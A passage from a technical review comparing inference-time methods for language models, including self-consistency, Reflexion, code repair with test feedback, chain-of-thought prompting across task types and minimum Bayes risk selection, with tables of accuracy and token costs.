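| Model and test | Model picks one of eight | Majority of the same eight | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 |
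| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 |

Counting was more accurate every time, although the two differences at 7B are small enough to be chance. Both methods chose from the same samples, so the difference must come from how they chose. Part of the problem is that the 1.5B model picked the first solution in the list about three quarters of the time.

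The gap narrows with size mainly because larger models' picks match the majority answer more often. On GSM8K, the pick differed from the majority answer on 30 of the 150 questions at 1.5B, 17 at 3B and 8 at 7B. When they differed and one of them was right, it was usually the majority. The 3B model's pick was right in only one of 28 such cases on MATH-500. The 7B model's pick was right in one of five on GSM8K and two of six on MATH-500, but these are far too few cases to tell whether a larger model would beat the majority vote. Mirzaei points out that its pick would have to be right in more than half of such cases to do so.

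Choosing also uses more input tokens, since the model has to read all eight solutions again. When the budget counts input as well as output tokens, the 3B model's loss on MATH-500 increases from 14.1 to 16.8 points.

Training can make a model better at judging solutions, and Kamoi and colleagues list large-scale fine-tuning among the conditions under which self-correction works. But a trained verifier's checks still use compute. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) tested a verifier trained to check solutions to competition mathematics problems, using Llama-3.1-8B and 32 checks per solution. The verifier needed eight times as much compute as self-consistency to reach the same accuracy. With 128 times the compute, it beat self-consistency's best result by 3.8%.

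### Reflexion without outside feedback

Mirzaei's 1.5B model never retried, because it approved all 300 of its answers, including the 26% on GSM8K and 54% on MATH-500 that were wrong. It might have rejected some if the prompt asking for a verdict had been worded differently. Since the model never retried, Reflexion's positive figures in the first two rows of the table of 36 comparisons are not evidence about reflection. Readers can discover this only from a record of how often the model retried.

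The forced version removes the verdict and always runs three rounds of reflection and retry. Mirzaei added it to test whether the mechanism works when it runs, and it isn't the method Shinn and colleagues proposed. It tells the model "Your answer may be wrong" even when the answer is right, so the model may replace any correct answer with a wrong one. It used four to seven times as many tokens as a single greedy chain, and its accuracy was the same in one setting and up to four points lower in the other five. Unlike best-of-8, it did not improve relative to the greedy chain with larger models.

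The standard version did retry on the 3B model, where it finished about 1.5 points below the baseline on each test, well within the margin of error. So the experiment gives no sign that standard Reflexion beats repeated sampling, but doesn't show that Reflexion is clearly worse either. Mirzaei didn't run the standard version at 7B.

Huang and colleagues found that other models besides GPT-4 also lost accuracy when they judged their own answers. After two rounds of self-correction on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its original answer in about three quarters of cases, and when a change affected correctness, it usually turned a right answer into a wrong one. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, a single round lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options in that test often sound plausible, and asking the model to look for problems can push it towards one of them. Llama-2 with 70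 billion parameters fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K after two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo fell only from 91.5% to 90.0%, and two other feedback prompts also failed to raise its score.

The same GPT-3.5 model's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose to 89.7% when the correct answer was used to decide whether to stop retrying. Some of that gain probably comes from elimination, because a model that retries only after a wrong choice has one fewer option each time.

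Self-correction can also appear to work because the first prompt was poor. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the original prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them. With GPT-3.5, criticizing and rewriting the text over seven calls raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. Huang and colleagues added the missing instruction to the first prompt and got 81.8% from one call, which self-correction then lowered to 75.1%.

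Newer reasoning models provide some contrary evidence. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that chains written one after another beat parallel self-consistency at matched compute, using a vote that gives more weight to chains in which the model was more certain of its tokens. The tests include OpenAI's open-weight reasoning models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. On the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, six sequential chains from the larger model scored 56.7% with the weighted vote and 50.0% with a plain majority. The weighting may therefore account for part of the advantage, but the difference is only two problems, and a test this small can't show how much. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that Mirzaei's findings for small models without long reasoning also hold for reasoning models.

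### Retrying when something can check the answer

Mirzaei acknowledges that mathematics is an awkward test for these methods. Self-Refine was meant mainly for gradual improvements, whereas a numerical answer is either right or wrong, and Reflexion's main results relied on outside feedback. Mirzaei chose mathematics because self-consistency can be used there for comparison.

If a program can check each answer, voting is no longer the right baseline. A simpler procedure is to ask the same question again until an answer passes. If each attempt is right with probability *p* and the checker makes no mistakes, the chance of success within *k* attempts is

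1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.4, at least one of five attempts succeeds 92.2% of the time. The program stops at the first success, so it makes 2.3 calls on average. In the two-answer case, voting over five samples with the same *p* was right 31.7% of the time. A checker helps even if the model learns nothing from its failures, so a test of Reflexion with a checker should give the baseline the same checker.

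Potamitis and Arora (2025), in *Are Retrials All You Need?*, compared a direct prompt, chain-of-thought, Tree of Thoughts and Reflexion on Game of 24, HumanEval and HotpotQA, using GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. They gave each method the same budget in dollars and let it retry unsolved problems until the money ran out. The simple prompts generally solved more problems than the elaborate methods. Chain-of-thought solved 94% of the Game of 24 puzzles, and with GPT-4o-mini at temperature 1.0 it solved all of them for half the budget.

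These results have two limits. HotpotQA has no checker that a real user could run, so the experiment used the hidden correct answer to decide when to stop. On HumanEval, the simple prompts, retried without feedback, solved most of the problems more cheaply but stopped improving early. Potamitis and Arora expect Reflexion and Tree of Thoughts to overtake them with a larger budget.

### Repairing code with real test results

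Programming is a better test of the original idea because a failed test can give the model new information. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) separated the value of that information from the value of another attempt. He gave three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model, 378 short Python tasks from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. When the first program failed, the model had up to eight retries. The retry prompts differed only in what they added to the original task. The table shows the share of tasks solved by the end, with total output tokens in brackets.

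| Added to the retry prompt | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 74.9% (63,000) | 77.8% (76,000) | 82.0% (49,000) |
| The failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% (90,000) | 70.9% (89,000) | 80.2% (59,000) |
| The failed program and the test output | 68.8% (129,000) | 73.5% (84,000) | 81.0% (55,000) |
| The same, with a written diagnosis before the new attempt | 68.8% (345,000) | 74.3% (284,000) | 82.8% (122,000) |

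The last row, which adds a written diagnosis, is the closest to Reflexion. On the 1.5B model it raised the share of solved tasks by 12.2 points over the first attempt, while asking again with no feedback raised it by 18.3 points and used less than a fifth of the tokens. Without the first row for comparison, the 12.2-point gain would look like a success. At 7B the two methods were statistically tied, but the written diagnosis used 2.5 times as many tokens. The test output made no detectable difference compared with the bare notice, even though it quoted inputs from the tests used for scoring.

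Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, in which a model shown its own failed program tends to make small edits to it instead of trying another approach. When the prompt included the previous attempt, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% when the prompt left it out. Asking for a diagnosis reduced this copying somewhat. Including correct solutions to other tasks in the prompt did no detectable harm, so the prompt's extra length wasn't the main problem.

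Anchoring does less harm when the first attempt is better. Verma repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder, another model family. The smallest DeepSeek-Coder model solved 20.1% of tasks on the first attempt, and it scored 13.8 points lower when retry prompts included its failed program than when it retried blind. For the 7B Qwen model, which solved 70.9% at first, the gap was 1.9 points. If the trend continues, including the old code wouldn't lower a stronger model's score, but that alone wouldn't make the feedback useful.

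In *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026), the test results did help, but only enough to offset the harm of showing models their failed code. İşcan tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 hard cases, in which eight earlier samples from a model had all failed. Each method had four new attempts per case. Blind retries solved 26 cases, while retries that showed the failed program solved only eight. Adding facts from the test run to the failed program brought the total back up to 26. Replacing those facts with generic bullet points gave 11, so their content seems to have mattered, although a smaller follow-up sample pointed the other way.

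Results favour repair more in larger models. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) used HumanEval to compare five independent samples with up to five successive attempts, where the model was given its failed program and the error message before trying again. A problem counted as solved if any attempt passed.

| Model | Solved with repair | Solved with five samples | Tokens for repair | Tokens for five samples |
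| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |

Repair did worse than sampling on the smallest model, matched it on one of the others and beat it on two. The margins are small, since 2.4 points on HumanEval is four problems. The temperatures also differed (0 for repair, 0.8 for sampling), so the error messages may not explain the whole difference.

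The evidence that repair uses fewer tokens is less convincing. Repair stopped as soon as a program passed, but the comparison counts all five samples for every problem. With a checker available, sampling could stop early too. The 70B model's samples averaged about 280 tokens each. If about as many problems passed on the first sample as on the first repair attempt, stopping at the first success would have taken roughly 65,000 to 80,000 tokens, compared with 112,000 for repair. Repair may have solved a few more problems with this model, but it probably didn't use fewer tokens than sampling that stops early.

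A better repair prompt may help more. Arimbur also asked models to work out what the error meant and what caused it before fixing the code, which is close to Reflexion's written reflection. After two repair rounds, the 70B model gained 12.2 points over its first-attempt score with this prompt and 6.7 with a minimal one. The 8B model gained 11.6 and 9.8 points. The 70B model's first-attempt scores varied by up to three points between runs, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. The test also didn't compare repair with sampling on the same budget.

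The strongest models in the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained 9.8 and 17.1 points from repair on HumanEval, but Arimbur didn't test them with independent samples. Their gains could come from the error messages or from having four more attempts.

The success of repair also depends on the type of error. Across the seven models, repair fixed about 77% of the HumanEval programs that failed because of an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave the wrong output. An undefined-name message identifies the fault, but when the output is wrong, the model has to find the mistake in its own logic. Arimbur suggests that for weaker models it may be best to repair errors that the message can pinpoint and draw a fresh sample for the rest.

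## Chain-of-thought across many kinds of task

Most of the experiments so far used mathematics or code, where chain-of-thought (CoT) usually helps and the main question is whether to add anything to it. It is less clear whether a model should write out its reasoning on other kinds of task.

### What written steps add

Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes text through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. A model with 64 layers does 64 rounds of processing per token, however hard the question is. Each round can compare many parts of the text at once, but if each step of a calculation needs the previous step's result, all the steps have to fit into the stack. Writing down an intermediate result avoids this limit, because the next step can then start at the bottom of the stack.

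Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone swaps pairs of them 200 times. A model that gives the final order immediately must combine all 200 swaps within its layers. If it writes down the new order after each swap, it only has to apply one swap at a time to the latest order.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what theorists have proved about this. The table gives the main results for transformers whose numerical precision grows slowly with input length *n*.

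| Steps written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Any problem that needs only a fixed number of states, such as the cups, which have 120 possible orders |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed and their number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved the results in the last two rows for a slightly idealised transformer. They knew of no concrete problem on which a logarithmic number of steps would help, so in theory a long serial problem needs a long chain.

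Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that with *T* written steps a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of *T* logic gates can. They also trained small transformers on four problems. Modular addition, which a machine can do in parallel, needed no written steps. The other three were combining permutations (the cup problem), repeated squaring and evaluating a logic circuit, in which each step depends on earlier results. A few layers were enough for these three with CoT, but without it the models either needed many layers or failed completely.

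The theorems describe what some setting of a model's parameters could compute as inputs grow without limit. They don't show that training finds that setting, or that the limit matters for a question of ordinary length. The advantage of CoT is proven if the model stores each number with a fixed number of bits, but if precision grows with the input, the advantage in the table depends on the assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than P, which Kolaitis and Sengupta list as an open problem. Chen, Peng and Wu proved a gap in 2024 that needs no such assumption, but for the models in the next experiment their guarantee applies only to prompts of at least about 10 to the power 10³⁴ tokens.

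### Testing the serial-computation account

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested whether the limit matters at practical lengths, using Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. In the direct condition, the prompt asked for the answer only, and the program cut off the output after 32 tokens on most tests, which left no room for working. In the chain-of-thought condition, the model could write up to 2,048 tokens.

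CoT raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on GSM8K and by 55 to 68 on MATH, a set of competition problems. It added between 0 and 4.6 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. On both mathematics tests, the gain also depended on the number of steps in the problem, as the table shows for the 32-billion-parameter model. Kurtulush measured this number by counting calculator steps on GSM8K and equations on MATH.

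| Steps in the problem | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, CoT | MATH, direct | MATH, CoT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% | 45.5% | 88.3% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% | 31.0% | 88.4% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% | 21.7% | 85.1% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% | 15.4% | 82.7% |

Accuracy with direct answering falls sharply as the number of steps increases, while accuracy with CoT falls only slightly. The last GSM8K group has just 14 problems, but the drop between three and four steps is based on hundreds of problems. The gap was about as large on GSM-Symbolic, which has the same problems with different names and numbers, so memorised answers don't explain the result.

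This is stronger evidence than the comparison between tests. MMLU and ARC differ from mathematics in many ways besides the number of steps, and models may have seen their questions in training. On ARC, direct accuracy was already 82 to 95%, which left little room for improvement.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the steps' content from the effect of the extra computation used to write more tokens. In an earlier test by Wei and colleagues, a row of dots didn't improve LaMDA's results, which suggests that the content matters, at least for that model.

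Kurtulush had also predicted that CoT would lower accuracy on MMLU and ARC by adding noise, but it didn't. A lack of serial computation can therefore explain why CoT adds little to a task, but not why it sometimes lowers accuracy.

### A survey of the literature and 20 datasets

The broadest evidence comes from *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (2024). Sprague, Yin and colleagues searched all 4,642 papers from three conferences held that year and found 110 that compared CoT with direct answering, with 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain from CoT was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects through a series of moves), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with CoT and 56.1 without.

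Sprague and colleagues don't count that 0.7-point difference as a success for CoT, because CoT also uses more computation.

Some papers reported large gains outside the three main categories, but many of those tasks contain hidden calculation or logic. In one, the model must decide whether a list of walking instructions leads back to the starting point, which requires counting steps. In another, the "moral scenarios" part of MMLU, the model must make two separate judgements and then choose the option that combines them. A few exceptions are harder to explain this way, including a dialogue-scoring dataset and a test of how well models state their own confidence.

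Methods that worked may be more likely to be published, so Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests with 14 models on 20 datasets. CoT raised accuracy by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH. It made little or no difference on tests of commonsense, language understanding and reading comprehension. The gain was in between on murder mysteries that require combining motive, means and opportunity. Including worked examples in the prompt had little effect on which tasks benefited.

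Thirteen of the datasets tested knowledge, commonsense or "soft" reasoning in ordinary language, for a total of 182 dataset-model combinations. CoT produced a statistically significant gain in 59 of these. MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, which include mathematics and physics questions, accounted for 26 of the gains. StrategyQA and the murder mysteries, which were designed to require several steps of reasoning, accounted for another 16. The remaining 17 were on the other nine datasets.

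To find out where the MMLU gains came from, Sprague and colleagues separated out the questions with an equals sign in either the question or the model's response. These accounted for up to 95% of the total gain. On the rest, direct answers were almost as accurate as CoT. A developer can't use this exact rule to decide when to ask for CoT, because it depends partly on the response. But sorting questions by subject, or checking whether they contain quantities to combine, should catch many of the same cases.

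### Planning and execution

Solving a calculation problem involves working out what to calculate and then calculating it. Sprague and colleagues tested which of these steps CoT improves. They had models turn each problem into a formal plan, written as a short Python program for mathematics or a set of logical statements for logic puzzles. In one version the model then gave the answer immediately, in another it worked through the plan step by step, and in a third ordinary software ran the plan.

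For example, in one GSM8K problem, Courtney counted 48 people and Kelly thinks this is 20% too high. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and executing it gives 40.

On many datasets, having the model write a plan and then answer directly gave only a small part of the improvement. Most of it came when the model also worked through the steps. Using software to carry out the plan worked better still in most settings, even though plans the software couldn't read were scored as wrong or, on multiple-choice questions, as random guesses.

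CoT therefore helps mainly with carrying out steps and keeping track of their results, which explains why some multi-step tasks gain little from it. MuSiQue questions, for instance, require several facts in sequence, but there is almost nothing to compute once the model has the facts, and CoT brought no overall improvement. Code can also carry out steps and keep track of results, so a system able to run it has a better option than CoT for many of the tasks where CoT helps most, and the calculation itself uses no output tokens.

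### A calculation and a rewrite

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting lets a model solve a multi-step problem as a series of easier ones. Suppose a tank contains 240 litres of water, a quarter leaks out, someone adds 30 litres, and then a third of the water is used. A model asked only for the amount left has to finish the whole calculation before it writes anything. With CoT, it writes 180, then 210, then 140, using each result to calculate the next. This might take 60 tokens instead of three.

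Suppose a hospital wants this note rewritten for the patient: "Febrile overnight. Commenced IV antibiotics for suspected cellulitis." A good version is "You had a fever last night. We think you have a skin infection, so we have started giving you antibiotics through a drip." The task requires the meanings of "febrile" and "cellulitis", but neither depends on the other, so the model can translate each term as it reaches it. Listing the definitions first would roughly double the output without producing anything the rewrite depends on.

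The rewrite also takes about 30 tokens, and the model can use everything it has written so far to choose the next one. Writing prose therefore already gives the model some room for step-by-step computation that it wouldn't have if it answered with a single number.

Whether chain-of-thought helps depends on the work a task requires rather than its format. If the note said "500 mg every six hours" and the patient needed the daily total, rewriting it would require a small calculation, and having the model work that out first could help.

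Sprague and colleagues tested longer writing with BiGGen Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that an LLM judge scores from 1 to 5. They asked each model to plan its response before writing it, and showed the judge only the response. The share of responses scoring 4 or 5 rose only slightly, although the tasks included mathematics and reasoning. This experiment tested planning, which the previous one suggests is the less useful half of CoT. In an experiment described later, CoT scored below a plain instruction on written explanations.

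### How written steps can do harm

Longer reasoning leaves more room for mistakes. If each step has a 2% chance of an error that the model never corrects, a chain of 20 steps is free of errors only 67% of the time. The risk is worth taking for the tank problem because the model can't easily skip the steps. When the model could have answered a question from memory, the extra steps add risk and cost for little gain.

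*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reviews research in which accuracy rose and then fell as chains got longer, and the best length shrank as models improved. It also cites a finding that wrong responses used 225% more tokens than right ones. Harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so that figure alone doesn't show that length causes errors.

Reasoning can also keep a model from doing what the prompt asks. In one experiment in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024), Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had to choose the best of four apartments. On the closest choices, CoT lowered its accuracy from 42% to 6%, largely because it often failed to name an apartment. On HumanEval, Kurtulush found that CoT lowered the smaller Qwen model's score from 74.4% to 45.7% but raised the larger one's from 62.2% to 85.4%. Kurtulush has no explanation for the drop.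 Without CoT, the smaller model beat the larger one, so output limits or formatting may have affected these scores.

Some of the evidence on instruction following favours CoT. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, ran Qwen3 4B on IFEval, where a program checks whether a response meets explicit requirements such as a minimum length. CoT raised its score from 65.4% to 75.3%, though this is only one small model. The software also prompted the model to give its reasoning separately from its answer, which probably helped, because reasoning left in the answer could break a rule about length or format. Developers who use CoT for writing should also keep the two separate.

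### Tasks on which thinking also makes people worse

Liu and colleagues looked to psychology for tasks where CoT might hurt. People sometimes do worse when they put their thoughts into words; describing a face, for example, can make it harder to recognise afterwards. Liu and colleagues chose six such tasks and predicted that CoT would hurt on three of them, where the trouble seems to come from language itself or from a preference for simple rules. On the other three, they expected differences between people and models to matter more. For instance, a model can retain a long list of apartment features that a person might forget.

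The table shows accuracy without and with CoT, except for the vehicle task, where it shows how many passes through a list a model needed to learn every label.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial grammar | 87.5% → 64.4% | 70.7% → 62.7% | 65.9% → 67.7% |
| Recognising a face | 64.0% → 51.2% | 44.0% → 29.6% | 97.8% → 94.8% |
| Vehicles with exceptions to a rule (passes) | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.4 → 5.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 |
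| Spotting a contradiction | 53.2% → 93.9% | 62.7% → 58.8% | 65.2% → 67.5% |
| Tilting cups of water | 38% → 40% | 42% → 38% | 42% → 38% |
| Choosing an apartment (clearest choices) | 80% → 87% | 72% → 84% | 81% → 95% |

In the vehicle task, one feature predicted the correct label 80% of the time, while each vehicle's unique colour identified it completely. The model saw the right label after every guess, so it could have memorised which label went with each colour. With CoT, GPT-4o got stuck at about 80% accuracy, the level that the one-feature rule would give. Asking for reasons seems to have pushed it towards a rule it could state.

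The grammar task shows a limit of the serial-computation account, since more capacity for serial work doesn't help if the model uses it to apply the wrong rule. The models saw 15 strings of letters produced by a hidden set of rules and had to judge whether a new string fitted. A linear number of written steps makes it possible to check a string against known rules of this type. But here the models had to infer the rules from examples, and most models did worse with CoT.

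The best-known figure from this work, a 36.3-point drop, compares two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7% on a subset of the grammar problems, while GPT-4o without CoT scored 94.0%. GPT-4o's 23.1-point drop with CoT is better evidence of the effect of reasoning.

The predictions for the other three tasks were less accurate than the first version of the paper suggests. That version reports no negative effects on these tasks, although Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro both got worse at spotting some contradictions. The conference version by Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) calls the effects mixed. The psychology literature is therefore useful for finding tasks on which CoT might fail, but a developer still has to test the model. Liu and colleagues picked all six tasks because people do badly on them, so the results can't show how common such failures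 are.

### Evidence for wider benefits

Aali and colleagues make the strongest case for using CoT more widely. They tested six models on seven benchmarks, four of them medical. A plain prompt averaged 61.4% and zero-shot CoT averaged 66.2%. Two methods that automatically searched for good worked examples, one of which also rewrote the instructions, averaged only 66.3%.

The next table compares the plain prompt with zero-shot CoT. The middle columns show average results for the five models that don't reason by default, and the last column shows the change for OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model.

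| Benchmark | Plain prompt | CoT | Gain | o3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | 14.9% | 26.3% | +11.4 | +0.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 62.6% | 71.5% | +8.8 | −2.2 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 49.9% | 55.8% | +5.9 | −0.2 |
| MedBullets (clinical exam questions) | 61.7% | 66.6% | +4.9 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 83.2% | 87.0% | +3.8 | −1.0 |
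| HeadQA (biomedical exam questions) | 84.4% | 87.8% | +3.4 | −0.9 |
| Medec (errors in clinical notes) | 56.2% | 58.9% | +2.7 | −0.1 |

The largest gain was on calculation, as Sprague and colleagues would predict. The other medical tests contain little mathematics, but their gains of 2.7 to 4.9 points were larger than the 0.7 points in that survey. Clinical questions may still require the model to combine several symptoms and rule out alternatives. The gains also varied between models. On MedBullets, Qwen3 4B gained 9.1 points and GPT-4o only 0.7. These differences are uncertain because the test has only 308 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of about five points.

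CoT raised GSM8K scores surprisingly little, probably because the plain prompt didn't stop the models from showing their working. Qwen3 4B scored 84.1% with the plain prompt, whereas a larger, older Qwen model scored only 23.1% under Kurtulush's 32-token limit. Sprague and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already write out their steps when a question calls for reasoning. The gain from CoT therefore depends on whether the baseline prevents written reasoning or merely doesn't request it. This difference matters more with newer models, on which the measured gains tend to be smaller. A developer choosing between two everyday prompts should expect gains closer to those of Aali and colleagues than to Kurtulush's.

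Aali and colleagues call zero-shot CoT the most cost-effective of their structured prompts. It added 164 tokens to the original prompt, while the two automatic methods added more than 1,700 each. But they didn't count the tokens the model writes, because they capped outputs at under 200. That is reasonable for comparing zero-shot CoT with the two automatic methods, since all three ask for reasoning, but misleading for comparing it with the plain prompt, which is only 26 tokens shorter. If output costs five times as much as input, 150 tokens of reasoning cost as much as 750 tokens of prompt. So zero-shot CoT may well be the cheapest way to get these gains, but it costs considerably more than the study's token counts suggest.

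### Legal reasoning and imposed structure

CoT seems likely to help in law, since a judge applies written rules to facts in several steps. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,389 Chinese documents on insider trading, mainly decisions by regulators and courts. The standard prompt described the case and asked for a complete chain of reasoning. A second told the model to follow six stages set out by legal experts, from the formation of the inside information to the penalty. A third told it to devise its own sequence of steps and follow them.

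This experiment shows the effect of prescribing the model's reasoning steps. It can't show whether CoT works better than answering directly, because even the standard prompt included a request for reasoning.

The experts' stages helped all four models with extra legal training and most of the general-purpose models. GPT-4o's score from an LLM judge rose from 68.5 to 89.0 out of 100. But the stages lowered the scores of five of the seven reasoning models, some by more than 30 points. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 94.8 to 62.7 and QwQ-32B from 93.7 to 59.9. Legal experts who examined the outputs found misapplied laws and invented analysis. They attributed these errors to the models having to abandon their own way of working through a case.

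DeepSeek-R1 also judged the outputs, so its own scores should be treated with some caution. But its judgments matched those of human experts on 88% of a sample of 380 outputs. A separate measure, the share of the experts' reasoning elements that appeared in the output, also fell, from 65.8% to 58.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 65.7% to 55.5% for QwQ-32B.

Models did better when they chose their own steps than when they followed the experts' sequence. A prompt for a reasoning model should therefore state what the answer must cover and let the model decide the order of its reasoning, unless tests show that a fixed sequence helps.

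### What newer models have confirmed

Sprague et al. and Liu et al. tested models from 2024 or earlier. Kurtulush's paper appeared in August 2026, but its models also date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model. The effect of problem depth therefore still needs testing on current models. Testing a reasoning model would need a different experiment, because keeping the visible answer short doesn't prevent hidden reasoning.

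Aali and colleagues partly recheck the earlier pattern on newer models, since four of the six they tested came out in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 14.7 points from CoT on medical calculations and 3.5 on biomedical exam questions, which fits the pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 9.3 and 0.8 points on the same tasks. Yu and colleagues also included reasoning models from 2025, but they compared only different ways of asking for reasoning.

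*BrainBench* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 on commonsense questions and found that extended thinking, in which a model reasons without a CoT prompt, helped on some types of question and hurt on others. It helped when the literal reading of a remark was wrong and the model had to consider the social setting. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics and on some that depended on the exact scope of a phrase, where the model's first answer was sometimes right.

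*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on questions about what other people believe or intend. Long deliberation was correlated with failure. Limiting thinking tokens reduced the problem, which is stronger evidence than the correlation alone that the length itself did harm. Some models also worked backwards from the multiple-choice options to justify one of them. Making them reach an answer before matching it to an option helped.

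A shorter prompt may not be enough to avoid these costs with reasoning models. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews studies in which such models wrote tens or hundreds of times as much text as ordinary models on trivial problems, with little gain in accuracy. Some kept reasoning even when told to answer directly or given the correct answer.

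## Combining several drafts when there is no answer to count

Self-consistency needs answers that a program can match exactly. A model asked for five summaries of a report will write five different texts, even if they all make the same points. Each text gets one vote, and choosing one at random is no better on average than writing a single summary. The same happens with translations, reports and stories.

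Some methods that replace the count return one of the drafts, and others build a new text from them. The table shows what each method adds to the 8,000-unit cost of five drafts, using the prices and lengths from the worked example in the first section. It assumes that a judge costs as much per token as the generator and replies in five tokens.

| Method | What happens after the model has written the drafts | Extra cost |
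| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum Bayes risk, simple similarity measure | A program compares every pair and returns the draft most like the others | Close to 0 |
| Universal self-consistency | The model reads all five drafts and names the most consistent | 2,025 |
| Fact-level voting | A program keeps the facts that recur, and the model writes them up (from 300 tokens of facts) | 2,300 |
| Draft synthesis | The model reads all five drafts and writes a new one | 3,500 |
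| Scoring by a judge | The judge scores each draft separately | 4,125 |
| Pairwise judging, or minimum Bayes risk with a judge | The judge makes 20 comparisons, covering each pair in both orders | 22,500 |

Most experiments on these methods give each one the same number of drafts, so they leave out the cost of choosing or merging the drafts. Here, that cost ranges from almost nothing to nearly three times the cost of the drafts themselves.

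### Picking the most typical draft

Minimum Bayes risk decoding (MBR) returns the draft that is most similar, on average, to the others. It needs N drafts and a measure *u* of how similar two texts are. For each draft *yᵢ*, a program computes

score(*yᵢ*) = Σ *u*(*yᵢ*, *yⱼ*) / (N − 1), summing over the other drafts *yⱼ*

and returns the draft with the highest score. The "risk" in the name is the expected difference between the chosen text and another text from the same model, and the other drafts serve to estimate it. If *u* is 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, the winner is the most common answer, so majority voting is a special case.

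Suppose a model writes three summaries of a council meeting. The similarity between A and B is 0.8, between A and C 0.3, and between B and C 0.4. The totals are:

- A: 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1
- B: 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2
- C: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7

B wins. Dividing each total by two gives the averages and doesn't change the order.

Suppose C differs because it reports that the treasurer resigned. By rejecting C, MBR avoids a serious error if the model invented the resignation, but discards the best summary if the treasurer did resign and A and B left it out. MBR can't distinguish these cases because the similarities are the same in both. More drafts don't help if most of them leave out the resignation, just as more votes don't help when a wrong answer is the most common one. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) notes that MBR is also limited, when it works on raw text, to returning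 a draft the model has already written.

MBR therefore suits tasks where errors vary between drafts and good drafts resemble one another. It works poorly for a story that should surprise the reader, or for a question on which reasonable people disagree, because it returns the majority view without indicating that there was another.

The choice of similarity measure makes a large difference. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) used five Llama models to write 30 drafts for each of the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4o then compared the chosen drafts with answers from GPT-4. The table shows the average change in win rate relative to greedy decoding.

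| Selection method | Change in win rate |
| --- | --- |
| MBR, with a judge scoring each draft against the others | +3.6 points |
| The same judge scoring each draft alone | +1.7 |
| MBR with BERTScore, which compares words in context | +1.5 |
| MBR with ROUGE-1, which counts shared words | +1.3 |
| MBR with an embedding model, which compares overall meaning | −1.4 |
| Longest draft | −3.5 |

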